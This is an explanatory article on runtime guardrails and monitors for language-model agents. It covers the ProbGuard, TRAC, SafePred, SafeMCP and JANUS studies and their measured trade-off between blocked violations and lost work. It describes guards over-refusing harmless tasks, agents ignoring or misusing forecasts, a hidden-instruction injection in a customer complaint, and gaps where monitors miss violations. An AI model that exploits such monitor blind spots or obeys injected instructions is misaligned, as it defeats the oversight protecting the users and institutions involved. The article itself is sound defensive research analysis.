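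Leaving a harmful event that nobody can block out of the model may make the enforcer allow an action that leads to a trap, whereas leaving out one of the agent's tools causes over-blocking. For example, if somebody misfiled a confidential document in the public folder, the bank's guarantee would not hold for any search that finds it.

Assumptions about helpful events carry a different risk. If the enforcer assumes that the lawyer always replies eventually, it can let the agent open cases that need a signature. If the lawyer then leaves the bank, the agent may wait indefinitely. Because the assumption has no deadline, the enforcer can never prove that it has failed. Assuming a reply within two days is more likely to be wrong but easier to check, and the bank would know when to ask another lawyer.

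Developers can also reduce refusals without new assumptions by giving the enforcer control over more events. The harness could check each search result before the agent sees it. If the result were confidential and a case were pending, the harness would withhold it until the agent had sent the report. The search would then no longer count as a reading, so the enforcer could allow it. This works if the check reliably recognises confidential material and the agent can write the report without the withheld result.

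## What happens when the enforcer estimates the chance of a violation?

An enforcer that assumes "the tool fails at most twice" treats two failures as possible and three as impossible. If it instead uses estimates of how often events occur, it can block an action because this agent would probably not find a compliant completion, even though one exists.

Suppose the bank has logged many sessions. When an agent has a pending case, its next action is to send the report with probability 0.7, to read the confidential file with probability 0.2, and to do something neutral, such as checking a calendar, with probability 0.1. Assume that the agent finishes compliantly once it has sent the report. Reading the file leads to the trap, and a neutral action leaves the agent in the pending state. If p is the chance of a compliant end from the pending state, then

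p = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × p,

which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Mathematicians call this kind of model a Markov chain: the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

When the agent proposes to open a case, the enforcer compares the estimated probability of staying compliant, 0.78, with its safety threshold, the lowest such probability at which it lets the agent proceed. The enforcer allows the action if the threshold is 0.7 but blocks it if the threshold is 0.9, even though the agent could have sent the report immediately afterwards.

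Of every 100 sessions that the stricter enforcer stops in this way, about 78 would have ended without a violation. This over-blocking happens even though the estimate is exactly right. Any threshold above 0.5 can stop sessions that are more likely to comply than not. That may still be sensible if a violation does far more harm than a refusal.

The estimate also depends on which other safeguards are in place, because 0.78 assumes the agent is free to read the file. If an exact enforcer blocks the reading and the agent then carries on as it would after a neutral action, the equation becomes p = 0.7 + 0.3p. Then p is 1, and refusing to let the agent open the case would prevent no violations. Suppose instead that the 0.2 is the chance that the agent ends the session without sending the report. An enforcer that can only block actions can't make the agent send it, so p stays at 0.78. Estimates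 are most useful for violations like this one, which no later block can prevent.

### How ProbGuard learns the probabilities

In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) describe a system, since renamed ProbGuard, that builds a Markov chain from an agent's past sessions. They tested it in simulation on self-driving cars and on household robots controlled by a language model.

The developer first records traces of the agent at work. For the household tests, Wang and Sun used tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark and ran each one 30 times with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

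Raw traces contain too much detail to count, so ProbGuard reduces each moment to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. Under one rule, the robot must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. This rule needs three predicates: whether the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time has run out. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so this rule has at most eight states. The developer also specifies which moves between states are possible.

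ProbGuard then counts the moves in the traces. Let nᵢ be the number of times the traces left state i, nᵢⱼ the number of times they went from i to j, and kᵢ the number of states that can follow i. The estimated probability of a possible move from i to j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Adding 1 to each count, a technique called Laplace smoothing, prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because it never occurred in the traces. Suppose a state has two possible successors, one safe and one unsafe, and the robot left that state 30 times in the traces, always for the safe one. The unsafe move then gets a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. If the robot has five such states ahead of it, its estimated risk is about 15%. That is enough to trigger an intervention at a threshold of 0.9, although no recorded run violated the policy.

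Next, a program called PRISM computes the probability that an agent in a given state will never reach an unsafe one. This takes 430 milliseconds on average, but the chain doesn't change during a session, so ProbGuard can store the results. Looking one up takes 5 to 28 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states.

At each step of the session, ProbGuard works out the current abstract state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below the threshold. In one of Wang and Sun's examples, a robot has put a fork in a microwave, and the unsafe state is a running microwave with a fork inside. The estimated chance of staying safe was 0.96 at the start and is now 0.66. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene two steps before the unsafe state. The robot can still take the fork out, and by the chain's estimate it would avoid the unsafe state in about two runs out of three, so the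 current state is not a trap.

ProbGuard can halt the agent or re-prompt it. Re-prompting adds a warning with the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction to the agent's instructions. If a robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the warning gives it a chance to turn the stove off first. The robot still chooses its next action, so it can ignore the warning.

### Halting and re-prompting a household robot

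The table gives Wang and Sun's results for the household tasks. The last two columns compare each setting with the runs that had no monitor:

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs avoided, per 100 | Completed runs lost, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | | |
| Halt at threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 38 | 49 |
| Halt at 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 35 | 39 |
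| Halt at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 19 | 18 |
| Halt at 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 11 | 10 |
| Re-prompt at 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 27 | 12 |

Halting at 0.9 cut unsafe runs by 94%, but largely because ProbGuard stopped most runs. Without a monitor, every run was either unsafe or completed. With ProbGuard, 87% of runs were neither, presumably because it had halted them. Halting 87% of runs at random would have left about 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard did only slightly better, so its forecasts seem to have distinguished only weakly between runs that would go wrong and runs that wouldn't.

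Re-prompting worked much better than halting at the same threshold. Per 100 runs, it avoided 27 unsafe runs and lost 12 completed ones, whereas halting lost more than one completed run for each unsafe run avoided. A mistaken warning does little harm if the agent can read it and carry on. But about one run in seven was still unsafe with re-prompting, which would be far too many if the unsafe outcome were a kitchen fire.

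These hazards also may not require a forecast. An enforcer that waits until the robot tries to switch on the microwave can still prevent the accident. AgentSpec prevented hazards this way with little downside in its own household tests, although those tests used different measures. Forecasting would be more valuable for hazards that a last-minute block cannot stop.

### Earlier warnings and false alarms in driving

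A moving car is a better test, because it can't stop instantly. Wang and Sun connected ProbGuard to Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and hand-written logic. Apollo doesn't use a language model, so this experiment tests the forecasting method rather than its use on language-model agents.

Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as one that requires the car to stop within 10 seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. ProbGuard handles these rules by adding a countdown to the abstract state. The countdown starts when the light and line appear, ends if the car stops, and leads to a violation state if it runs out. This is the same construction as the product automaton, with probabilities added to the transitions.

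Wang and Sun measured how many seconds before each violation the estimate first fell below the threshold. They also counted how often ProbGuard flagged runs in which nothing went wrong:

| Violation | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping for a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
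| Not stopping for a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping for a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Not stopping in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Safe runs flagged** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run. A monitor that flags every run will detect every violation, often very early, even if it cannot predict violations.

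The results at 0.3 are more informative, because ProbGuard flagged no safe runs and still warned before all seven violations. Four warnings came at least six seconds ahead, which is useful. The other three came less than a second ahead. One came 0.01 seconds ahead, which was too late for the car to react because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

Wang and Sun attribute the false alarms to strict thresholds and to errors in the learned chain. Their choice of training runs may also have contributed, because they built the chains from scenarios designed to produce violations, including a left turn meant as a stress test. In that scenario, the estimated collision risk for a slow car was 47% even when no other vehicle with priority was ahead. An enforcer that applies such estimates to ordinary driving will greatly overestimate the risk of accidents.

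### What 30 traces can support

Wang and Sun give ProbGuard a statistical guarantee. If it learns from enough traces, its estimated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, they calculate that the driving chains need between 185 and 1,016 traces. The household chains, for which the guarantee covers a wider class of rules, need between 530 and 100,000. Wang and Sun used 30 traces per task or scenario, and they say that their experiments test whether the monitor is useful but do not certify it.

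A standard bound shows how much accuracy is lost. To estimate one probability by counting, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 185. With 30 runs, the guaranteed error is about 0.25. That is a worst-case figure, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is also wide. If the bank estimated its 0.78 from 30 sessions, the interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.93. The bank couldn't tell whether the agent was below a threshold of 0.7 or above one of 0.9.

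Estimates for rarely visited states are even less certain. If the agent puts a fork in the microwave in six of the 30 runs, the estimate of what happens next is based on only those six.

Small errors can also grow when an agent stays in the same state for a long time. Suppose that at each step the bank's agent sends the report with probability 0.1%, reads the file with probability 0.1%, and otherwise does something neutral. Its true chance of complying is 0.5. If the bank estimates the two probabilities as 0.15% and 0.05%, each is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but the estimated chance of complying rises to 0.75.

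This is a serious problem in driving, where Wang and Sun's car stayed in the same abstract state on more than 99.9% of steps. With smoothing, the wider guarantee would have needed an impractical number of traces, so they used the raw frequencies. These need fewer traces but give any move missing from the data a probability of zero. If a violation happens in one run out of 20, there is about a 21% chance that it appears in none of 30 traces, and the chain's estimated probability of a violation would then be zero.

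Developers also have to choose the threshold from limited data. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on a monitor that stops a model when its latest safety score is too low, points out that a false-alarm rate measured on a small sample may understate the true rate by chance. For example, a developer who sees no false alarms in 20 safe runs can't rule out a true rate of 14%. The monitor, from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, calibrates its threshold to allow for this uncertainty.

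### When the current state leaves something out

More traces reduce the error in the counts, but they don't help if the states omit something important. Suppose half of the bank's agents have already drafted the report when they open a case, and 95% of these go on to comply. Of the other half, only 61% comply. A chain without a predicate for the draft gives every agent the average probability of complying, 0.78. With a threshold of 0.9, the enforcer stops all the agents, including those that have drafted the report. With a threshold of 0.7, it lets them all through, including those that haven't. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors of this kind.

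In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested how much an agent's earlier history matters. They collected 357 traces by running Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. The five risk levels in their chain, from "safe" to "violated", depend on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone.

A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test firmly rejected the Markov assumption, which is that only the current level matters. But a monitor that also used the previous level caught exactly the same share of violations, with the same share of false alarms, as one that used only the current level. The Markov assumption can therefore be false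 without much affecting which runs a monitor stops.

This chain has no state for finishing a task safely, so an agent in it either stays at some level of risk or eventually breaks a rule. Over an unlimited number of steps, the estimated chance of a violation is 100% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore estimate the chance of a violation within the next five steps. This horizon matters as much as the threshold, because a longer one raises every estimate.

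The monitor used a separate chain fitted to each type of task. It flagged 94.7% of violating test runs, on average 3.7 steps early, but also flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The test included only 38 violating and 34 safe runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

Most of this accuracy could have come from the type of task alone:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
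|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks, all before the first step, would have caught 97% of the violations across all 357 runs and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The trained monitor's results were almost the same, so the experiment gives little evidence that the chain can predict which runs of a given task type will violate the policy.

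The violation counts may also be too high. The labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used, and they can't show whether it removed personal details from an email before sending it. If every email the agent sends after reading customer data counts as a leak, a monitor trained on those labels will learn to stop harmless emails too.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a tool that developers can use to check a chain before relying on it. The tool compares a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state. It also tests whether the chain reproduces how long real runs take to succeed, and gives an uncertainty interval for each estimate. If either test fails, the developer should divide the traces into groups, for example by task type, before counting. On held-out traces from seven controlled test systems, the fitted chains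 predicted the share of runs that had succeeded by each step to within about five percentage points. The tool has not yet been validated on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks.

### When the agent no longer behaves as it did

A policy automaton remains correct when a company replaces the language model behind its agent, because the rules haven't changed, but a learned chain may no longer be accurate. ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and doesn't update them during use, so it applies the old model's probabilities to the new one. If the new model is more careful, the enforcer blocks too often, and if it is less careful, the enforcer misses violations.

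Manipulation is a harder problem. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden instructions telling the agent to read the confidential file. The abstract state is still "pending", so the estimate is still 0.78, even if the agent is now almost certain to obey. The traces came from ordinary sessions, so the chain is least reliable when somebody is attacking the agent. An exact enforcer would still block the agent from reading the file.

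Halting can also remove the evidence that a halt was unnecessary. If ProbGuard halts every session that reaches a certain state, later logs will contain no sessions that continued from there and complied. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) shows how useful such sessions can be. It describes a rule for ending long runs, based on the theory that an agent still working after many steps was probably stuck. The developers switched the rule off after deployment data showed that 97.4% of tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded. To find such errors, a developer has to let some flagged sessions continue or use warnings that the agent can ignore.

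### Sampling the agent's next steps

An enforcer can sample the agent's own model several times to see what it would do next, and count how many samples break a rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, build a monitor called TRAC that works this way. It needs no stored traces from past sessions and no Markov assumption, because each sample is based on the whole session so far. It also adapts automatically to a new model. If a customer's message has manipulated the agent, the samples should reflect that, as long as the model's input includes the message.

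TRAC's rules are formulas in linear temporal logic. A labelling function, which can be another language model, decides which events named in the rules have just happened. TRAC then rewrites each rule to state what is still required. For example, "eventually pick something up, and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" once the agent has picked something up. If a rule reduces to "false", the agent has violated it.

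To predict violations, TRAC samples several continuations of three steps each and applies the rules to them. If the share with a violation reaches a set limit, TRAC intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions:

- **Resampling:** generate five possible outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Injecting:** add what remains of the threatened rule to the agent's prompt, and tell the agent to check that it complies.
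- **Switching:** take the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task.

Each method ran 40 times in each of three text-based simulations: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and mixing paint. The agents already had the rules in their prompts at every step but sometimes broke them. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents' task scores didn't fall significantly.

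This is encouraging, but each intervention may have failed to help in some cases. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results makes success look more reliable than it would be for a developer who has to choose one in advance. The size of the improvement also varied between models and simulations.

A few samples give only a rough estimate. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of breaking a rule within three steps, five samples will contain no violation about a third of the time. Taking five samples would also require 15 extra model calls for every real step. Temperature is another source of error. Alamdari and colleagues set it to 0.8 for the predictions and 0.2 for the agent's real actions. A higher temperature makes a model's output more varied, so the samples show what a more erratic version of the agent might do.

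In the paint-mixing simulation, an agent that opens a door must go through it on the next step, and it may not enter the bedroom. Opening the bedroom door breaks neither rule, but the agent must then break one of them. A three-step forecast will show this violation if the samples include the agent opening that door. An exact search would need no samples to block the agent from opening it.

The bank's trap is harder for TRAC to detect. After "open, read", its rewritten rules require the agent to send something eventually but forbid it from ever sending anything. The rewriting doesn't always detect such a contradiction, so TRAC can report that nothing is wrong yet. Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that these cases are rare in real specifications, though combined policies are a likely exception. Sampling can also miss the trap, because the agent may spend its next three steps reading more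 files.

TRAC's forecasts also leave out how the environment responds to the agent's actions. After the first sampled step, the model keeps generating actions without receiving any new input. If the bank's agent searches the records, the samples can show what it might do next, but not whether the search will return a confidential file. Predicting the search result requires a model of the environment as well as the agent, and researchers have begun to use language models for this.

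## How well do language models foresee that an action will lead to a violation?

Many developers have neither a policy automaton for their agent nor enough logged sessions to learn a chain of probabilities the way ProbGuard does. Several guardrails from 2026 therefore use a world model, usually a language model, to predict what each action will lead to, including how the environment will respond.

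Most of them use some version of the same loop. Suppose the bank's agent has a pending case and wants to read the confidential file:

1. The agent proposes to read the file.
2. The world model predicts that the agent will read the file and then send the report.
3. A gate compares this forecast with the rules. Sending after reading breaks Rule B, so the gate blocks the reading.
4. The agent receives the forecast and proposes to send the report first.
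5. The world model and the gate check the new proposal in the same way.

The loop detects this trap without searching an automaton, but only because the forecast includes the forbidden message. If the forecast had shown the agent only reading more files, the loop would have missed the trap, as can also happen with TRAC's samples.

### Five guards and how far they look ahead

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) guards agents that operate a desktop computer, and *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) guards agents that operate a phone. The guard in *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sits on the server that supplies an agent's tools. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to write a forecast and to judge it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a language model, which makes each check much faster.

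| Guard | What it predicts | How far ahead | What triggers a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | the next screen and the action's effect on the task, both in words | one step, plus a summary of later effects | a risk score above a threshold |
| SafeMCP | the next state and the tools that would be dangerous there | one step, plus the tool call after it | the label "unsafe" for the next state |
| JANUS | a short account of what the agent will most likely do | the rest of the session | a verdict that harm will follow, not just that it may |
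| SeerGuard | the next screen, in words | one step | the label "unsafe", which ends the task |
| DreamGuard | the next value of a numerical summary of the session | one step, with a score for hazards further off | either of two risk scores above its threshold |

In SafePred's main example, an agent needs a different version of Python for a project and changes the one its operating system relies on. The project then runs, but other services break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. To foresee this kind of harm, SafePred's world model summarises an action's long-term effect directly instead of simulating later screens one by one. Chen and colleagues rejected step-by-step simulation because errors would build up and an attacker could intervene at any point.

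SafeMCP labels the next state "critical" if nothing has gone wrong but a further call could cause a serious failure. It then allows the current call but withdraws the dangerous tools. In one example, an agent gains administrator access to a system, and SafeMCP withdraws the tool for disabling the firewall. The agent opens the specific ports it needs instead. This interrupts the agent less than a block does, but withdrawing the wrong tool can create a trap. The bank's agent, for example, would be trapped if it lost the sending tool while a case was pending.

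### One expected future

Each of the five guards judges a single expected future and doesn't check whether every continuation would break the policy. JANUS's instructions, for example, are to predict what the agent is "most likely to do next".

Suppose a world model correctly predicts that the bank's agent will open a case, read the file and then send the report. A guard that blocked the agent from opening the case would be acting too soon, because the violation could still be avoided afterwards. The guard could wait and stop the agent from reading the file instead.

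A correct forecast of a compliant ending is more conclusive, because a single compliant completion shows that the prefix isn't bad.

DreamGuard's training also relies on one continuation of each session. Lin and colleagues use recorded sessions that ended in a hazard to teach it to recognise growing risk. The step just before the hazard gets the value 1, and earlier steps get progressively lower values. A step close to the hazard therefore gets a high value even if the agent could still have avoided the hazard at that point.

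The formal definitions behind SafeMCP come closer to the idea of a dead state. Wang and colleagues call a state unsafe if a catastrophic failure has occurred or if every available action leads to another unsafe state. They define the unsafe states as the largest set that fits this description, but the set of all states also fits it, so they presumably mean the smallest. The smallest set would leave out the bank's trap, because the agent can put off the violation by reading more files. In practice, SafeMCP labels states with a language model that learned from examples, rather than computing either set.

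### What the developers reported

The table shows how often agents behaved unsafely and how often they completed their tasks, with and without a guard. The definitions of both measures differ from test to test, so comparing rows doesn't show which guard is better.

| Guard and test | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred, desktop tasks (OS-Harm) | 13% → 1% | 22% → 35% |
| SafePred, web tasks with hidden attacks (WASP) | 45% → 2% | 63% → 98% |
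| SafeMCP, simulated tools (ToolEmu), GPT-4o | 58% → 1% | 25% → 22% |
| SafeMCP, same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% → 6% | 54% → 42% |
| JANUS, office and banking tasks (AgentDojo) | 17% → 5% | 68% → 68% |
| JANUS, long computer tasks (LPS-Bench) | 84% → 8% | not reported |
| SeerGuard, phone tasks, Gemini 3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
| SeerGuard, same test, GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |

Yu and colleagues combine their main results into weighted scores, and the SeerGuard rows show the underlying rates calculated from those scores. The completion figures cover only the low-risk tasks. With Gemini 3.1, the combined scores are better with SeerGuard at every weighting, although the agent completed about a quarter fewer of the low-risk tasks. It refused none of these tasks without SeerGuard and 26% with it.

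Task completion rose in SafePred's tests and fell in SeerGuard's, perhaps because of what each guard does after a block. SafePred explains the risk and lets the agent revise its action and its plan, whereas SeerGuard ends the task. A false alarm therefore does much more harm with SeerGuard, and its model raises many. In a separate test on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded sessions, the model's precision and recall imply that it flagged 81 of the unsafe sessions and 41 of the safe ones. The model was also often wrong about a single step, correctly answering 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people and 50% for guessing.

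There is little evidence that SafePred helps with delayed harm in particular. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. Without a guard, the agent broke the policy in only three of these tasks, so SafePred could prevent at most three violations, and it prevented all of them. They report that the agent completed 35% of the 44 tasks with SafePred, which isn't a whole number of tasks. Their other figures imply that it completed 11, compared with 10 without a guard.

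SafePred was also only slightly better than reactive guards at judging individual actions. It labelled 90.6% of them correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current output. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions, and these errors add up over a long task. On OS-Harm, it nearly doubled the tokens used per task and roughly tripled the time each task took.

Wang and colleagues generated SafeMCP's training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three benchmarks they tested it on. The results therefore don't show how well SafeMCP would predict the effects of unfamiliar tools. Wang and colleagues say that applying it in new domains without extensive local data remains a goal.

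The most direct evidence that forecasts help comes from JANUS. Xiong and colleagues compared several versions of their guard. The first column averages the share of successful attacks over three benchmarks, and the second gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed:

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full guard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Judges the session without writing a forecast | 12.3% | 55.7% |
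| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Receives a summary of the true continuation | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Removing the forecast from a model that had learned to rely on one might exaggerate the forecast's value. But the version never trained to forecast did even worse, which suggests that learning to predict also improved the model's judgement. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

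JANUS was much less effective early in a session. When the guard had only the first quarter of each session, 28.0% of attacks succeeded on average. That average fell to 17.5% when it had half the session and 7.2% when it had the whole session.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long sessions, and each check took an average of 25 milliseconds. As with ProbGuard's early warnings, the 96.3% figure means little without knowing how much useful work the agent still completed. In a live test, Lin and colleagues report task utility of 90.38% and a safety rate of 72.92%, so more than a quarter of outcomes were still unsafe.

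### Optional advice and an enforced gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the approach itself rather than a new guard. They ran each agent in three settings: without a world model, with one it could consult but did not have to follow, and with a gate that checked eligible actions before they ran and blocked those whose predicted risk was too high. The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and the same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

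One of the two benchmarks, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows such as filing reports and handling complaints. It scores agents from 0 to 100 on safety adherence, which means staying within limits on tools, data and information sharing, and on task completion. Each cell gives safety first and completion second:

| Agent model | No prediction | Optional prediction | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|
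| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised safety for all four models, but its effect on completion varied. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10 points in safety and lost 8 in completion, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 8 points in safety and lost 1 in completion. Small differences may be due to chance, because three baseline scores for the same Qwen agent ranged from 76.8 to 78.8.

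The gate was less successful on the other benchmark, IS-Bench, which consists of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models, including from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. This may be because household tasks often require a precaution, such as switching off a fan before cleaning it. A gate can block the cleaning, but the agent still has to find and carry out the precaution.

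In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pouring, and the world model suggested switching off the strip first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the compliant completion the world model had suggested didn't exist. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model lowered its risk estimate to 0.45, although the strip was still live. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the pouring, and the task failed its safety check.

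With the gate, agents also used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task on HarnessAudit as they did without predictions, and about 3.2 times as many on IS-Bench. Each blocked action requires a new proposal and another forecast, and the request for each may repeat the session history and the rules.

Letting agents choose whether to consult the world model used fewer resources but did little for safety. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit sessions and in at most 16% of IS-Bench sessions. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it on IS-Bench. On HarnessAudit, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%.

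Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, also found that agents were reluctant to consult world models, even when doing so would have improved the agents' foresight. Larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Agents that did consult a world model often misused it. Some considered only one possible future, some overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning, and some didn't compare the outcomes of different actions.

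In several sessions from Zhao and colleagues, agents treated a forecast as permission. In one, an agent had prepared a compliance report and planned to file it before checking it with the world model. The world model predicted zero risk because the report contained no private details, which gave the agent another reason to file it. The agent did so, but the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

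These results come from four agent models, none among the strongest available in late 2026. Better models may forecast more accurately, but they won't necessarily consult a forecast more often, given the trend Qian and colleagues found.

### High accuracy and missed violations

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They stopped each recorded session at a proposed action and asked seven models to predict violations. The models had to judge the proposed action itself at the first horizon, the action after it at the second, and so on, up to six actions on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench.

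Accuracy can be a misleading measure of these forecasts because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions break a rule:

| Predictor | All actions judged correctly | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 8 violations and wrongly flags 4 safe actions | 94% | 80% |
| Finds 2 violations and flags no safe actions | 92% | 20% |
| Always predicts "safe" | 90% | 0% |

Recall, the share of violations found, drops from 80% to zero in this example, while accuracy drops by only four percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several models. Accuracy stayed fairly stable beyond the first horizon, but recall fell sharply, and so did the models' ability to name the rule at risk. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and some recovered at later horizons on IS-Bench.

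Predicting one step at a time didn't reliably help. At the sixth horizon, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it predicted step by step, but it found fewer violations than when it judged the action directly. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it predicted directly, so specialised training may help with longer forecasts.

The labels in this experiment come from one recorded continuation, so a model has to predict what the agent did as well as judge whether it was allowed. If a model predicts a violation that the agent could easily have committed but didn't, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Some of the errors at longer horizons may therefore be wrong predictions about the agent's choices.

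For the same reason, the experiment can't measure whether models recognise traps. Suppose a recorded session of the bank's agent runs "open, read, read, send". Only the last action breaks a rule, so the first read is labelled "safe", even though it makes a violation certain. A model that recognised the trap and warned against that read would be marked wrong at the first horizon. To test for traps, researchers would need to label each prefix by whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule.

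### Reversed forecasts and a copy of the environment

In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the feedback in the enforced-gate setting to see whether agents used what the forecasts contained. These are the HarnessAudit scores for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
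| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts, so that "risky" became "safe" and "safe" became "risky", raised safety to 90.1. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the gate now blocked most of what the agent tried, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, reversed forecasts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score therefore can't show whether a guard predicts correctly without a measure of completed work.

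Zhao and colleagues also take the result for unrelated text as evidence that agents don't rely on the content of forecasts. But in that condition, they removed the explanation and kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky. The gate could still block the right actions, which may be why safety didn't fall. Task completion fell by more than 10 points, perhaps because the agent no longer had information about why its action had been blocked or what to try instead. If so, the explanation mainly helps the agent finish its task.

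In the sandbox condition, the researchers replaced the forecast with a real result by first running each action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the outcome against the available safety rules. For Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, the sandbox was no safer than a normal forecast. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, it raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7, so inaccurate forecasts may have been a larger part of the problem for that model.

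Even a perfect sandbox checks only the action the agent proposes. It would let the bank's agent read the confidential file while a case is pending, because reading the file breaks no rule. To prevent this, the guard would also have to check whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule after reading the file.

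## When is an early block worth its cost?

A guard that blocks almost everything is safe but useless, as Zhao and colleagues showed in their experiment with reversed forecasts. Deciding when to block means weighing what an early stop saves against the harmless work it interrupts.

### What an early stop saves

An early block can prevent effects that somebody would otherwise have to undo, and it leaves the agent with more options. In the bank example, an early block only delays the reading, while a late one leaves somebody at the bank to deal with an unreported case.

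Stopping early can also avoid wasted work. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop a coding agent's runs when they looked likely to fail. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs, 22 of which would have succeeded. In that case, the monitor stopped 32 runs, including 3 of those 22. It did little damage because more than four in five runs were going to fail anyway.

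### What it costs

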